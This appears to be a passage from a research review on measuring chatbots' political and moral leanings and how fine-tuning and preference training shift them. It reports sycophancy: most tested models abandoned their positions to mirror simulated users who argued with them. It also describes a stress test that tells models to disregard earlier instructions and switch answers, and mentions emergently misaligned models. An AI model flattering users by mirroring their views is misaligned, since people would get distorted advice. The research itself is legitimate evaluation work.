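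The turbine example may also have a simpler explanation. A chatbot that tends to answer "no" would reject both the pause and its repeal, whatever it said about birds. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study that found such a yes–no bias in models but not in people. The same study found that models preferred inaction to action even more than people did, which fits the Waterloo result better. Asking whether the pause should stay, instead of whether to repeal it, would separate the two explanations. The study's two phrasings may already have done this.

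The lean towards the status quo was clearest in policy advice. The researchers saw no strong sign of it in recipes or home heating, and they call their result for cars tentative. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) adds that chatbots recommended electric cars more often to users in Norway than in Canada, but in both countries less often than people were already buying them. Only the policy questions came in tightly controlled pairs, so the comparison between subjects is rough. Still, a single "status quo bias" score for all these subjects would overstate the bias in recipes and understate it in policy advice.

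### Writing requests on hundreds of issues

People often ask chatbots to write about an issue without asking for an opinion. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) tests models with such requests. It combines 212 political issues and 3,916 request templates from real conversations with chatbots, keeping the users' spelling mistakes. Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative version, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad", which makes about 2.49 million requests in total. In their experiments, the researchers used 1,000 of the templates and sampled five answers per request from each of eight models.

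A model judge classed each text as only positive, mostly positive, neutral, mostly negative, only negative or a refusal. The researchers counted a model as having a clear stance on an issue if at least half its texts fell into one class. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini, with the two positive classes combined and the two negative classes combined.

| Version of the issue | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Refusal | No class reached half |
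|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 67 issues | 69 | 44 | 0 | 32 |
| Positive | 167 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 33 |
| Negative | 0 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 15 |

The model's answers to the positive and negative versions differed mostly because it wrote what people requested, and averaging them would again give a fairly balanced result. The neutral row is better evidence of its defaults. For example, the model wrote positively about gender-inclusive language and reducing carbon emissions, and neutrally about the ethics of abortion. These tendencies held across a thousand differently worded requests, so they can't be quirks of a single wording.

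The more positive the model's default texts on an issue were, the less often it wrote a wholly negative text when a user requested one (a correlation of −0.65). It complied with requests for negative texts on 30 more issues than with requests for positive texts. This gap may not be political, since 25 of the 212 issues concern crime or hateful ideologies, and a model has good reason not to praise, for example, domestic violence.

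All eight models had very similar defaults, and the published version, *IssueBench* (2026), reports the same for ten. Newer models seem to differ more. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) applied the method to six models and 107 issues from the Swedish election of 2026. GPT had a clear tendency on 84 issues, but on 77 of them it tended to write a balanced text. Grok had a clear tendency on 59 issues and wrote wholly favourable texts on 50 of them. Claude had one on 52 issues, of which 31 were balanced and 21 favourable. Ranking the models by their number of clear tendencies would put GPT first of the six, although it took sides far less than Grok.

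No model in the Swedish study wrote mainly negative texts on any of the 107 issues. *MillStone* (2025) tested nine models on disputed questions and found that all of them leaned towards the "pro" side overall, by as much as 78.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. The models may favour most of these proposals, but the results could also come from how the questions name the proposals.

Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, provides evidence for the second explanation. A template such as "Write an essay about X" needs a phrase in place of X, and that phrase can suggest a position even when the researcher means it to be neutral. Chalkidis wrote 2,700 requests from templates and had Claude Opus 4.8 write another 2,700 in the style of real users. The requests covered three policy issues and three international conflicts. For the same model, topic and user's stance, the two sets gave systematically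 different results. The gap was clearest for neutral requests, where templates exaggerated the model's lean in the direction of the inserted phrase.

The templates were also less realistic. Three people compared sets of three requests and judged which was most likely to come from a real user, with ties allowed. They chose the templated request 24.7 percent of the time, the model-written one 36.1 percent and the real one 39.2 percent. The gap between the templates and the other requests was even larger when three language models judged them. A model that recognises a test might answer differently, but Chalkidis didn't examine this. The comparison of stances covers only two models and six topics, so it doesn't show how much of the lean in the larger studies comes from the templates. Researchers could check by inserting opposite proposals into the templates, such as keeping a tax and abolishing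 it, and seeing whether the model favours both.

### Requests from opposite political sides

OpenAI's political test, published in October 2025, varies the slant of questions on the same topic and checks the replies for signs of bias, such as one-sided coverage. Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, pairs requests from opposite political perspectives and compares how fully and how well the model helps each side.

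A test of this kind measures whether a model treats two sides alike, not its stance. A model that wrote equally good essays for and against rent control would pass such a test, even if it argued for rent control whenever a user asked about it neutrally. The three versions of each issue in *IssueBench* can reveal both how evenly a model treats the two sides and which side it favours when asked neutrally.

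A model can also treat opposing views equally by agreeing with every user. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested 13 assistants on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese, first with direct questions and then in debates with simulated users who held different views. Sycophancy was two to three times as common in the debates. Most models that had seemed to hold a position when asked directly began to mirror the user once the user offered arguments. Only Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 kept their positions.

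If a model supports rent control when talking to supporters and opposes it when talking to opponents, its average stance is neutral, and it treats both sides the same. It could score highly on a test of even-handedness for the same behaviour that a test of sycophancy penalises. Someone who wants to know what the model would tell them about rent control needs to see the result for each kind of user.

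### Survey questions and requests for advice

Most early studies of models' values used survey questions with fixed answers, but by 2024 researchers had found serious problems with this method. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) recounts that models sometimes favoured the first option, and that paraphrasing a question or forcing the answer onto a fixed scale changed the result. A 2024 study, however, found the larger models fairly consistent across paraphrases and translations, though less so on controversial topics. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) add in *Probable but Not Valid* that models' survey answers depend heavily on the order and labels of the options, and that the option a model rates most probable as its first word often isn't the one it gives when it writes out its answer.

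Newer models still have some of these problems. In Won and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes favoured an answer letter regardless of which option it stood for. The earlier Claude Opus 4 often refused to take a side in *MillStone* even when instructed to, while other models rarely refused. But some newer models answer very consistently when the question stays the same.

*Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) compares survey questions with requests for advice. It uses 55 items from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, favouring those on which countries disagree most. In the survey format, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 rated how justifiable homosexuality is from 1 to 10. In the advice format, a parent wrote that their 19-year-old son had just come out as gay, that the grandparents wanted them to call it wrong, and that they didn't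 know what to do.

Pourdavood asked Claude each survey item five times. On 40 of the 47 items with more than one usable answer, Claude gave the same answer every time. Pourdavood then removed the instruction to choose the option that best represented Claude's view. Refusals rose from 14.9 to 44.4 percent, but on the 33 items that Claude answered under both conditions, the scores were almost the same (correlation 0.98), so the instruction doesn't seem to have created those positions. The 33 items leave out many of the questions about religion and unwelcome neighbours, which Claude refused most often, so the result is weaker evidence about those subjects.

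On 31 of the 47 items, Claude's answers were outside the range of the 90 countries' averages. Pourdavood describes these as positions that no human population holds, which makes Claude sound more unusual than it is. Claude gave homosexuality 10 out of 10 each time, but a country could average 10 only if every respondent chose it. The highest country average was 9.02, so some people there must also have answered 10.

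To test whether cultural context mattered, Pourdavood added a sentence such as "I'm writing to you from Egypt" to the requests for advice, naming one of 12 countries. Another call to a Claude model placed each reply on the original survey scale, and a human coder who checked 40 of the replies agreed closely (a weighted kappa of 0.93). No country's average shift exceeded 0.174 standard deviations, and none was statistically significant.

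These averages could hide some changes, because acceptance gets a high score on the question about homosexuality but a low score on the question about gay couples as parents. If replies became more conservative on both, the raw shifts would have opposite signs and could cancel. Counts of individual changes are more informative. Of 545 comparisons with survey data, about three quarters showed no change. Of the 138 that did change, 83 moved towards the average in the user's country and 55 moved away. Pourdavood collected only one reply to each request that named no country, so some of these changes may be ordinary variation between repeats.

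According to the paper's summary, Claude adapted its rhetoric, but not its positions, to the country. The evidence for the change in rhetoric is thin, since the mix of direct, balanced and deferential replies was much the same for every country. The mix varied far more by topic. Claude clearly recommended one position in 80 percent of replies about gender and family, but in only 13 percent of replies about moral questions such as abortion and euthanasia. On the moral questions it still usually leaned towards one side, but gave more space to the other.

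### A user's country and an assigned perspective

*LLMs and Cultural Values* found that models' answers changed with both the language of the prompt and an instruction to answer from a particular cultural perspective. The researchers put 63 survey items to ten models in 11 languages, with and without the instruction, and collected 332,640 answers. The instruction brought the answers closer to those of people in the relevant country than asking in that country's language did, and using both was no better than giving the instruction in English. Even so, the models' answers stayed closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

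This is compatible with Pourdavood's result, because the two studies used different kinds of prompts. An instruction to answer from an Egyptian perspective requests the answer a typical Egyptian would give, while someone who only mentions living in Egypt hasn't requested that and may want to hear another view. Pourdavood cites a similar study of GPT models, in which telling the model to answer as a person from a given country brought its answers closer to that country's for 71 to 81 percent of countries. The studies also used different models, so the type of prompt may not explain the whole difference.

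### Whether unstable answers can be measured

Some researchers conclude from such results that language models have no stable values to measure. They would argue that if a chatbot opposes pausing wind turbines in one answer and defends the pause in the next, the wording produced its "position", along with any value profile built from such answers. Others treat the way the answers change as the finding. In their view, the six chatbots in the Waterloo study may have had no fixed stance on turbines, but their advice fits a preference for existing policies well.

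The first step is to repeat each question. If a model's answers to an identical question vary as much as its answers to different versions, there is no pattern to explain. But consistency on one wording is weak evidence of a preference, because a model that always chooses option B is also perfectly consistent. Testing the model on new wordings gives stronger evidence, since a real preference for existing policies should predict its answers to questions that weren't used to discover it.

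A reliability coefficient shows how well a ranking of issues by support should hold up when researchers change the wording. It compares the variance between issues with the variance that comes from particular wordings and from repeats:

$$\rho=\frac{\sigma^2_{\alpha}}{\sigma^2_{\alpha}+\sigma^2_{\gamma}/W+\sigma^2_{\varepsilon}/(WR)}$$

*W* is the number of wordings per issue and *R* is the number of repeats of each wording. The three variances are those of the terms *α*, *γ* and *ε* in the earlier equation. The general effect of a wording, *β*, drops out because it moves every issue by the same amount and so does not change their order. Suppose the variances are 0.04, 0.04 and 0.12. Asking one wording ten times gives a reliability of 0.43, and more repeats could not raise it above 0.5. Asking ten wordings once each also takes ten answers per issue, but gives a reliability of 0.71.

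Several studies suggest that the direction of an effect carries over to new wordings better than its size. *AfriSyCo* (2026), a test of sycophancy around African-language content, measured the effect of assertive framing with three families of prompts. The effect was positive in all three, at 42.5, 28.5 and 20.1 percentage points. Each of the seven models also showed a positive effect on average, ranging from 9.2 to 47 points. The overall average of 30.4 points is therefore a poor prediction for any particular wording or model. A version in Twi, a language of Ghana, gave a qualitatively different result, so even the direction isn't guaranteed to carry over.

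*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* found a similar pattern in models' statements about Schwartz's values. Changing the model's assigned role, the definitions of the values or the answer scale mostly changed how strongly the model endorsed a value, and seldom whether it was for or against it. Answers were more consistent across prompts for tradition than for benevolence and security, so a single stability score would hide differences between values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that describing a situation shifts a model's whole value profile in a particular direction, rather than only scattering the answers more widely. This suggests the shift is systematic, although a convincing test would also reword each situation and check that the profile moves the same way.

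The sceptical view is most convincing for results that rest on one pair of wordings, such as the 64.5-point shift between two equivalent versions of a choice. It is less convincing for the preference for existing policies, which appeared across 24 scenarios and in newer models, and for the default stances in *IssueBench*, which held across a thousand templates. The remaining doubt about those stances is whether the inserted phrases cause part of the lean, since they change little from template to template.

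How well a test of new wordings shows whether a model's answers are stable depends on who writes the wordings. In their study of Reddit dilemmas, Huang and colleagues had five language models revise the prompts and found that choices between courses of action stayed highly stable, while answers to questionnaires changed moderately. But they had told those models to make the prompts clear and suitable for language models. Real users leave out details, complain, and digress, so an answer that stays the same across five clear paraphrases may still change when a real user asks the question.

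## Following values through training

Rewording a question shows how a finished model responds to different users, but not where its leanings came from. To find that out, researchers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, ask each copy the same questions and compare the answers. They also vary the training data and method, so they can often say what caused a change.

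### Drift magnitude and drift time

Bhatia and colleagues took their 550 questions from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts about values written by people in 75 countries. They had GPT-4o rephrase the prompts as questions, sorted the questions by meaning into 22 groups, and kept 11 on which people clearly disagree, such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. GPT-4o then labelled the stance of every answer at each checkpoint. The researchers checked only 100 of these labels and approved 92 percent, but Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged 25,000 answers and chose the same label as GPT-4o 93 percent of the time.

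The researchers describe value drift with two numbers. Drift magnitude is the change in the average probability of stance *s* on topic *T* between checkpoints *t* and *t′*. Drift time is the share of the training steps that pass before the stance comes close to its highest or lowest point, where "close" means within that point's 95 percent confidence interval:

$$M_s(t,t')=v_{t'}(T)_s-v_t(T)_s,\qquad \text{drift time}=\frac{\text{steps until the stance is close to its extreme}}{\text{all steps between } t \text{ and } t'}$$

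Suppose neutrality on immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.68 over 6,000 steps and is already close to its peak at step 600. The drift magnitude is 0.38 and the drift time is 0.10. Drift magnitude compares only the start and end of the run, so a stance that rose by 0.30 and then fell back to its starting value would have a drift magnitude of zero. A curve through all the checkpoints would show the rise and fall.

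### Fine-tuning on WildChat and Alpaca

Bhatia and colleagues started with four base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family. They fine-tuned each model separately on two popular datasets. WildChat contains real conversations with ChatGPT, and Alpaca contains instructions and answers that an older OpenAI model wrote.

Training on WildChat raised the probability that the smaller Llama model was neutral on immigration by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 500 steps in a run of about 6,000, so 0.09 corresponds to roughly the first checkpoint, and the shift may have come earlier. Training on Alpaca raised the same model's probability of neutrality by only 0.01 and its probability of supporting immigration by 0.15. The other models and topics followed the same general pattern.

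The datasets themselves differ in the same way. Among the examples related to the test questions, 72.3 percent of WildChat's were neutral and 67 percent of Alpaca's were supportive. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62 percent were refusals or near-refusals and 38 percent discussed several sides. The refusals and near-refusals probably come from GPT-3.5, which wrote many of WildChat's answers and often declined to give opinions. People usually choose these datasets to teach a model to follow instructions, and may not realise that their choice also affects its stance on immigration.

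The models' benchmark results gave no warning of this drift, because the values changed outside what the scores measured.

### Preference training on ordinary data

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned models on pairs of better and worse answers, using three methods. PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a reward model on the pairs, then trains the language model to give answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned version. DPO (direct preference optimization) makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one without a reward model, using the fine-tuned version as a reference. SimPO drops that reference and adjusts the model much less once the better answer leads by a set margin.

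The researchers conclude that this stage causes "minimal to no value drift". Their results for UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, are less clear. The table shows changes in percentage points.

| Topic | Stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| | Neutral | −5 | −13 | −10 |
| | Oppose | +1 | +6 | 0 |
| Immigration | Support | +11 | +2 | +18 |
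| | Neutral | −10 | −12 | −17 |
| | Oppose | 0 | +10 | −1 |
| Climate change action | Support | +20 | +1 | +27 |
| | Neutral | −18 | −10 | −24 |
| | Oppose | −1 | +10 | −3 |

SimPO raised support for immigration by 18 points. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised it by only 15, yet the researchers present that rise as evidence that fine-tuning shapes values strongly. With 50 questions per topic, a 5-point change could easily be chance, but rises of 20 and 27 points are hard to dismiss. A weaker version of the claim holds for these topics, since none of the three methods turned support into opposition. The models mostly became less neutral, possibly because human and model raters tend to mark down refusals, and a model that refuses less often has to say something about the issue.

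DPO's result on abortion is a small example of cancellation. Neutral answers became 13 percentage points less likely, and support and opposition gained almost equally. With support coded as 1 and opposition as −1, the average would have moved by only 0.01.

### Preference pairs that disagree about values

The better and worse answers in ordinary preference data seldom differ in stance, so Bhatia and colleagues also built a dataset in which each pair was meant to take opposing stances. A larger Qwen model wrote two replies to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a given value and one opposing it. The researchers marked the supporting replies as better in one set of training runs and the opposing replies as better in the other. The prompts and replies were the same in both sets, so any difference between the results must come from which replies were marked as better.

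The next table shows the average change in the stance that the training rewarded, in percentage points, over the 11 topics for the smaller Llama.

| Fine-tuned on | Stance rewarded | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Support | 0 | +42 | +17 |
| WildChat | Oppose | +5 | +49 | +1 |
| Alpaca | Support | +5 | +11 | +2 |
| Alpaca | Oppose | +36 | +27 | +2 |

Preference training can change the values a model expresses when the paired responses differ in those values. Starting from a model trained on WildChat, DPO raised support for abortion by 84 points in one run and opposition to it by 90 points in the other.

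The differences between methods are harder to interpret. The researchers conclude that PPO largely preserves the values from fine-tuning, and attribute this to its penalty for straying from the fine-tuned model. The WildChat results fit that conclusion, but after fine-tuning on Alpaca, PPO lowered support for climate action by 41 points when the training rewarded opposition, and on average it moved the model further than DPO did. The Alpaca figures are uncertain, because the paper prints identical drift magnitudes for the Llama and Qwen models, which is almost certainly a copying error. DPO's large effect after WildChat may be partly due to its learning rate, which controls the size of each training step and was 20 times higher than for the other two methods.

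The averages also hide large differences between topics. In the run with the 11-point average, support for abortion rose by 41 points, while support on the topic of racism fell by 24. The average size of the change, regardless of direction, was 18 points.

The family values topic also has a labelling problem. In the training data, "support" meant support for inclusive and non-traditional families, and "oppose" meant a defence of traditional ones. But GPT-4o had to judge whether an answer supported "family and relationship values", and praise for traditional families could easily count as support. In the WildChat run where DPO rewarded the traditional side, measured support rose by 18 points and measured opposition by 20. The model may just have become more traditional, though these figures could make it seem divided about families.

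### Training on a mixture of two groups' opinions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the balance of opinion in the training data more finely. They used multiple-choice questions from US surveys on which two groups' most common answers differ. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had no more than a high school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For the political parties, they trained on 100 questions, each in 25 wordings, and kept another 100 for testing.

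For each pair of groups, they made 11 versions of the training data, with the first group's opinions making up 0 to 100 percent of the examples, in steps of 10 points. They then trained three open base models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, in five ways. All five began with supervised fine-tuning, and four then added DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has the model write several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the average for those answers.

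If *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of questions on which the model gives the first and the second group's most common answer, and *p* is the first group's share of the training data, then:

$$\text{Agr}(p)=\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2},\qquad \text{Amp}(p)=\begin{cases}\text{Agr}(p)-p & \text{if } p>0.5\\ p-\text{Agr}(p) & \text{if } p<0.5\end{cases}$$

An agreement score of 0.5 means the model agrees with both groups equally often. A positive amplification score means the model agrees with the majority group more often than its training data did. For example, fine-tuning the Llama model on data in which 60 percent of the opinions were Democratic gave an agreement score of 0.72, so the amplification was 0.12, or 12 points.

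On reworded versions of the training questions, amplification averaged 15 points after fine-tuning alone and 17 after fine-tuning followed by DPO. It was only 4 points when GRPO followed DPO, but 13 when DPO followed GRPO. Liu and colleagues write that every model and pair of groups showed amplification, but their detailed results include one exception, at −5.7 points. On questions held out of training, the models still moved towards the majority group, but generally by less than the imbalance in the data.

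Part of the amplification comes from how the researchers scored the answers, because they recorded only the option the model rated most probable. A model that gave the Democratic answer a probability of 60 percent on every question would match its training data exactly, yet its agreement score would be 1. When the researchers used all the probabilities, amplification fell, most of all after fine-tuning alone, but did not disappear. Amplification was also much weaker when models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

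### Undoing a learned preference

Liu and colleagues also tested whether further training could rebalance a one-sided model. They started with 11 Llama checkpoints whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of fine-tuning worked every time as long as 40 to 60 percent of the opinions in the new data were Democratic, and the starting point made little difference.

With DPO, balanced data left the models close to where they had started. The researchers needed data with a clear majority of Democratic opinions to bring a strongly Republican checkpoint back to 0.5, an even balance. Some checkpoints never reached it, especially on paths with both DPO and GRPO. When GRPO came last, 4 of the 11 Llama checkpoints did not reach 0.5 with any of the mixtures, and neither did 5 Qwen checkpoints and 8 from OLMo, the third model. A developer who adds balanced data at the end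 of training therefore can't assume that it will remove an earlier lean.

The learning rate for fine-tuning in this comparison was also 40 times that for DPO and GRPO, which may partly explain fine-tuning's ability to overwrite earlier training. Developers often use a higher rate for fine-tuning, so the result is still relevant in practice, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the methods themselves.

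### Equal scores with unequal stability

Models trained in different ways can reach similar agreement scores but respond very differently to later pressure. Liu and colleagues tried five ways of pushing 297 Llama checkpoints towards the group they agreed with less. The mildest was a remark in the prompt that, for example, most people give the other group's answer. The other four were telling the model to disregard earlier instructions and choose the other answer, altering its internal activations, halving the change from the last stage of training, and fine-tuning it on 40 opposing examples.

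They measured the flip rate, which is how often a model switched to the other group's answer on questions where it had given its preferred group's answer. The table shows the results for checkpoints with two stages of training. "Neutral" means an agreement score from 0.4 to 0.6.

| After first stage | After final stage | Checkpoints | Told to switch | Last stage halved | 40 opposing examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
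| Neutral | Democratic | 15 | 39% | 13% | 29% |
| Democratic | Democratic | 20 | 14% | 1% | 26% |
| Republican | Democratic | 8 | 2% | 59% | 37% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 3 | 58% | 7% | 27% |
| Republican | Neutral | 2 | 7% | 1% | 28% |
| Democratic | Neutral | 4 | 5% | 21% | 39% |

The models in the top three rows all end with a Democratic lean. Those that started neutral switched on 39 percent of questions when told to, compared with only 2 percent for those that started Republican. When the researchers halved the last stage of training, the formerly Republican models switched more often than the formerly neutral ones, on 59 percent of questions. No single measure of stability would describe these models well, and the agreement score describes their stability even less well.

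The test's design partly explains the reversal. If the last stage turned a Republican model Democratic, weakening that stage should bring back some of the Republican answers. The effect of the instruction is less obvious. Fine-tuning on an even mixture trains the model on contradictory answers to the same question. Liu and colleagues found that this left the models with little confidence in any option, which may make their answers easier to change. In the other two models, checkpoints that started out neutral also changed their answers more often in response to prompts.

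Some of these comparisons are weak. Three of the groups contain only two to four checkpoints. "Democratic" covers every score above 0.6, so two groups with that label could differ in how strongly they lean. A model that switches when told to may be good at following instructions rather than unstable in its opinions.

### Transfer through task data

Developers often train a small "student" model on answers from a larger "teacher", a method called distillation. Liu and colleagues tested whether a teacher's opinions pass to the student when the training data contains no opinion questions. They chose pairs of Llama teachers that leaned towards opposite groups and had each teacher answer 5,000 questions from a test of common sense, knowledge or mathematics. They trained three smaller models on the answers, then asked these students the survey questions.

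The two teachers' students differed in the expected direction in every average the researchers report, but not by much. On the questions covered in the teachers' training, the teachers' agreement scores were 62.8 points apart on average, while the students' were 5.6 points apart for OLMo, 3.6 for Llama and 1.5 for Qwen. On the other questions, the gaps were between 1.0 and 3.8 points.

The cause of the transfer is uncertain. In the common-sense test, where the options are numbered 1 and 2, some teachers chose option 1 for 13 percent of the questions and others for 95 percent. A student could therefore have learned to favour low or high numbers, which would affect its answers to numbered survey questions even if no opinions were transferred. But the gap also appeared when the task used lettered options or worked maths solutions, so a preference for certain numbers can't fully explain it.

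### Opinions or option numbers

The teacher models may have learned which option numbers to choose as much as which opinions to express. When Liu and colleagues listed the options in reverse order, the results usually reversed too, so that a model trained on mostly Democratic answers tended to give Republican ones. This would happen if the model had learned to answer "2" to a particular question, whatever option 2 was. Memorised numbers can't explain the smaller shifts on questions that were not in the training data, although a general preference for high or low numbers might. The three ordinary instruction-tuned models that the researchers tested were also sensitive to the order of the options.

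Training that changes a model's multiple-choice answers may also leave its prose unchanged. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models to choose the letters of survey answers made no discernible difference to their free-form responses, so someone asking such a model for advice might not notice the change. The written answers that Bhatia and colleagues studied are better evidence about advice, even though the training data in that study was less tightly controlled.

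### Narrow training and unrelated topics

Training on one topic can change a model's answers on others. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* fine-tuned a model on survey answers about one topic at a time, then measured how closely its answers on each of the other topics matched people's. The match improved for nearly every pair of training and test topics. The paper notes that the topics overlap, since some questions about religion are also about politics or gender.

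In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) found shifts on much less closely related subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a large commercial model, on 200 economics questions with dry, factually defensible answers that leaned right or left. The data mentioned no parties or politicians and passed OpenAI's moderation checks. Training on the right-leaning answers moved the model's answers to the right on most subjects tested, including criminal justice and the environment, and training on the left-leaning answers moved them to the left. Answers on everyday matters such as planning a holiday also shifted, though not every category changed. Accuracy on a mathematics benchmark stayed within 1 percentage point of the original model's, so the change would not have been detected from that benchmark alone.

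A single left–right score could miss that a model has become more willing to express extreme views on both the left and the right, because these would partly cancel when averaged. On leading questions meant to draw out hard-right views, the right-leaning economics model's extremity score rose from 0.09 to 0.28, on a scale from 0 to 1. On similar questions about hard-left views, it rose from 0.11 to 0.31. These questions invite extreme answers, so the scores don't show how often the model would express such views in normal use.

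Graham and colleagues also gave the original model five of the training examples in its prompt instead of fine-tuning it. Its answers shifted in the same direction, but by less. The model evidently already associated certain views on economics with views on other subjects, and fine-tuning strengthened that association.

Other narrow training has produced changes without a clear political direction. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of a Qwen model to name teams from the American South as its favourites and another to name teams from coastal states. Both changed in similar ways, although Terry had expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. They expressed more support for gun rights and for abortion, and sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9, where the original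 model had almost always answered 9. Some of these shifts are in opposite political directions, so a left–right average might show little change.

Not all of this is a change in values. When Terry asked the models to explain their ratings, some replies were nonsense, and one model that had answered 1 for gay marriage called marriage equality a basic human right. The training may have damaged the models or taught them to state opinions that the original avoided. Researchers should rule out these explanations before describing scattered answers as opposing shifts in values.

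*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) also reports scores that moved in opposite directions. It gave models a moral questionnaire before and after fine-tuning them on what it calls misaligned trivia. The largest model's average over six dimensions rose by only 0.19, but its care score rose by 0.75 and its equality score fell by 0.56. The equality scores varied a lot, so the size of that fall is uncertain. Questionnaire scores are also a poor guide to the advice a model gives.

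### Evidence about causes

The strongest causal evidence comes from experiments that changed only the opinions in the training data. Bhatia and colleagues swapped the "better" and "worse" labels, and Liu and colleagues changed the share of Democratic answers. Both kept the questions and the starting model the same, so the resulting differences are effects of the data. The comparison between WildChat and Alpaca is less conclusive because the two datasets also differ in size, style and subject matter. Stance is a likely cause, since each dataset's stances match those of the model trained on it, but length or a habit of refusing could also have contributed.

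Both main studies used small open models, with at most 8 billion parameters, and fairly short training. Commercial developers use larger models, more training stages and far more varied data, which could weaken these effects or change their direction. The GPT-4.1 result shows that a larger commercial model can also shift after narrow fine-tuning, but that experiment didn't test the other findings.

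The topics are also limited. Drift is easy to measure on abortion and immigration because they have recognisable sides, which questions about a job offer or a quarrel with a friend often lack. Neither study shows whether training a model to be neutral on immigration would also make it more reluctant to recommend accepting a job offer.

### Changes between released versions

Researchers outside a company can rarely identify the cause of a change between two released models, because the developer may have altered the data, the methods and the base model at once. They can still measure the change. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) tested released models on matched pairs of politically opposed requests and scored how consistent the answers were in sentiment and in helpfulness. From Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.1, the average of the two scores rose from 36.5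 to 44.4 percent, but sentiment consistency fell from 48.6 to 29.8 percent while helpfulness consistency rose from 24.4 to 59.0 percent. Both scores fell between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, so they do not always move in opposite directions.

A change between model versions can also affect only some users. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) ran the same scripted conversations about abortion with xAI's Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. The newer version no longer adapted its answers to liberal users but still adapted them to conservative ones. An average over all users would show less adaptation but hide that conservative users still received it. The comparison uses 50 conversations per political identity for each version and a single model as judge. Grok 3 is no longer available, so its sample cannot be enlarged, and the comparison was possible only because the earlier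 conversations had been saved.
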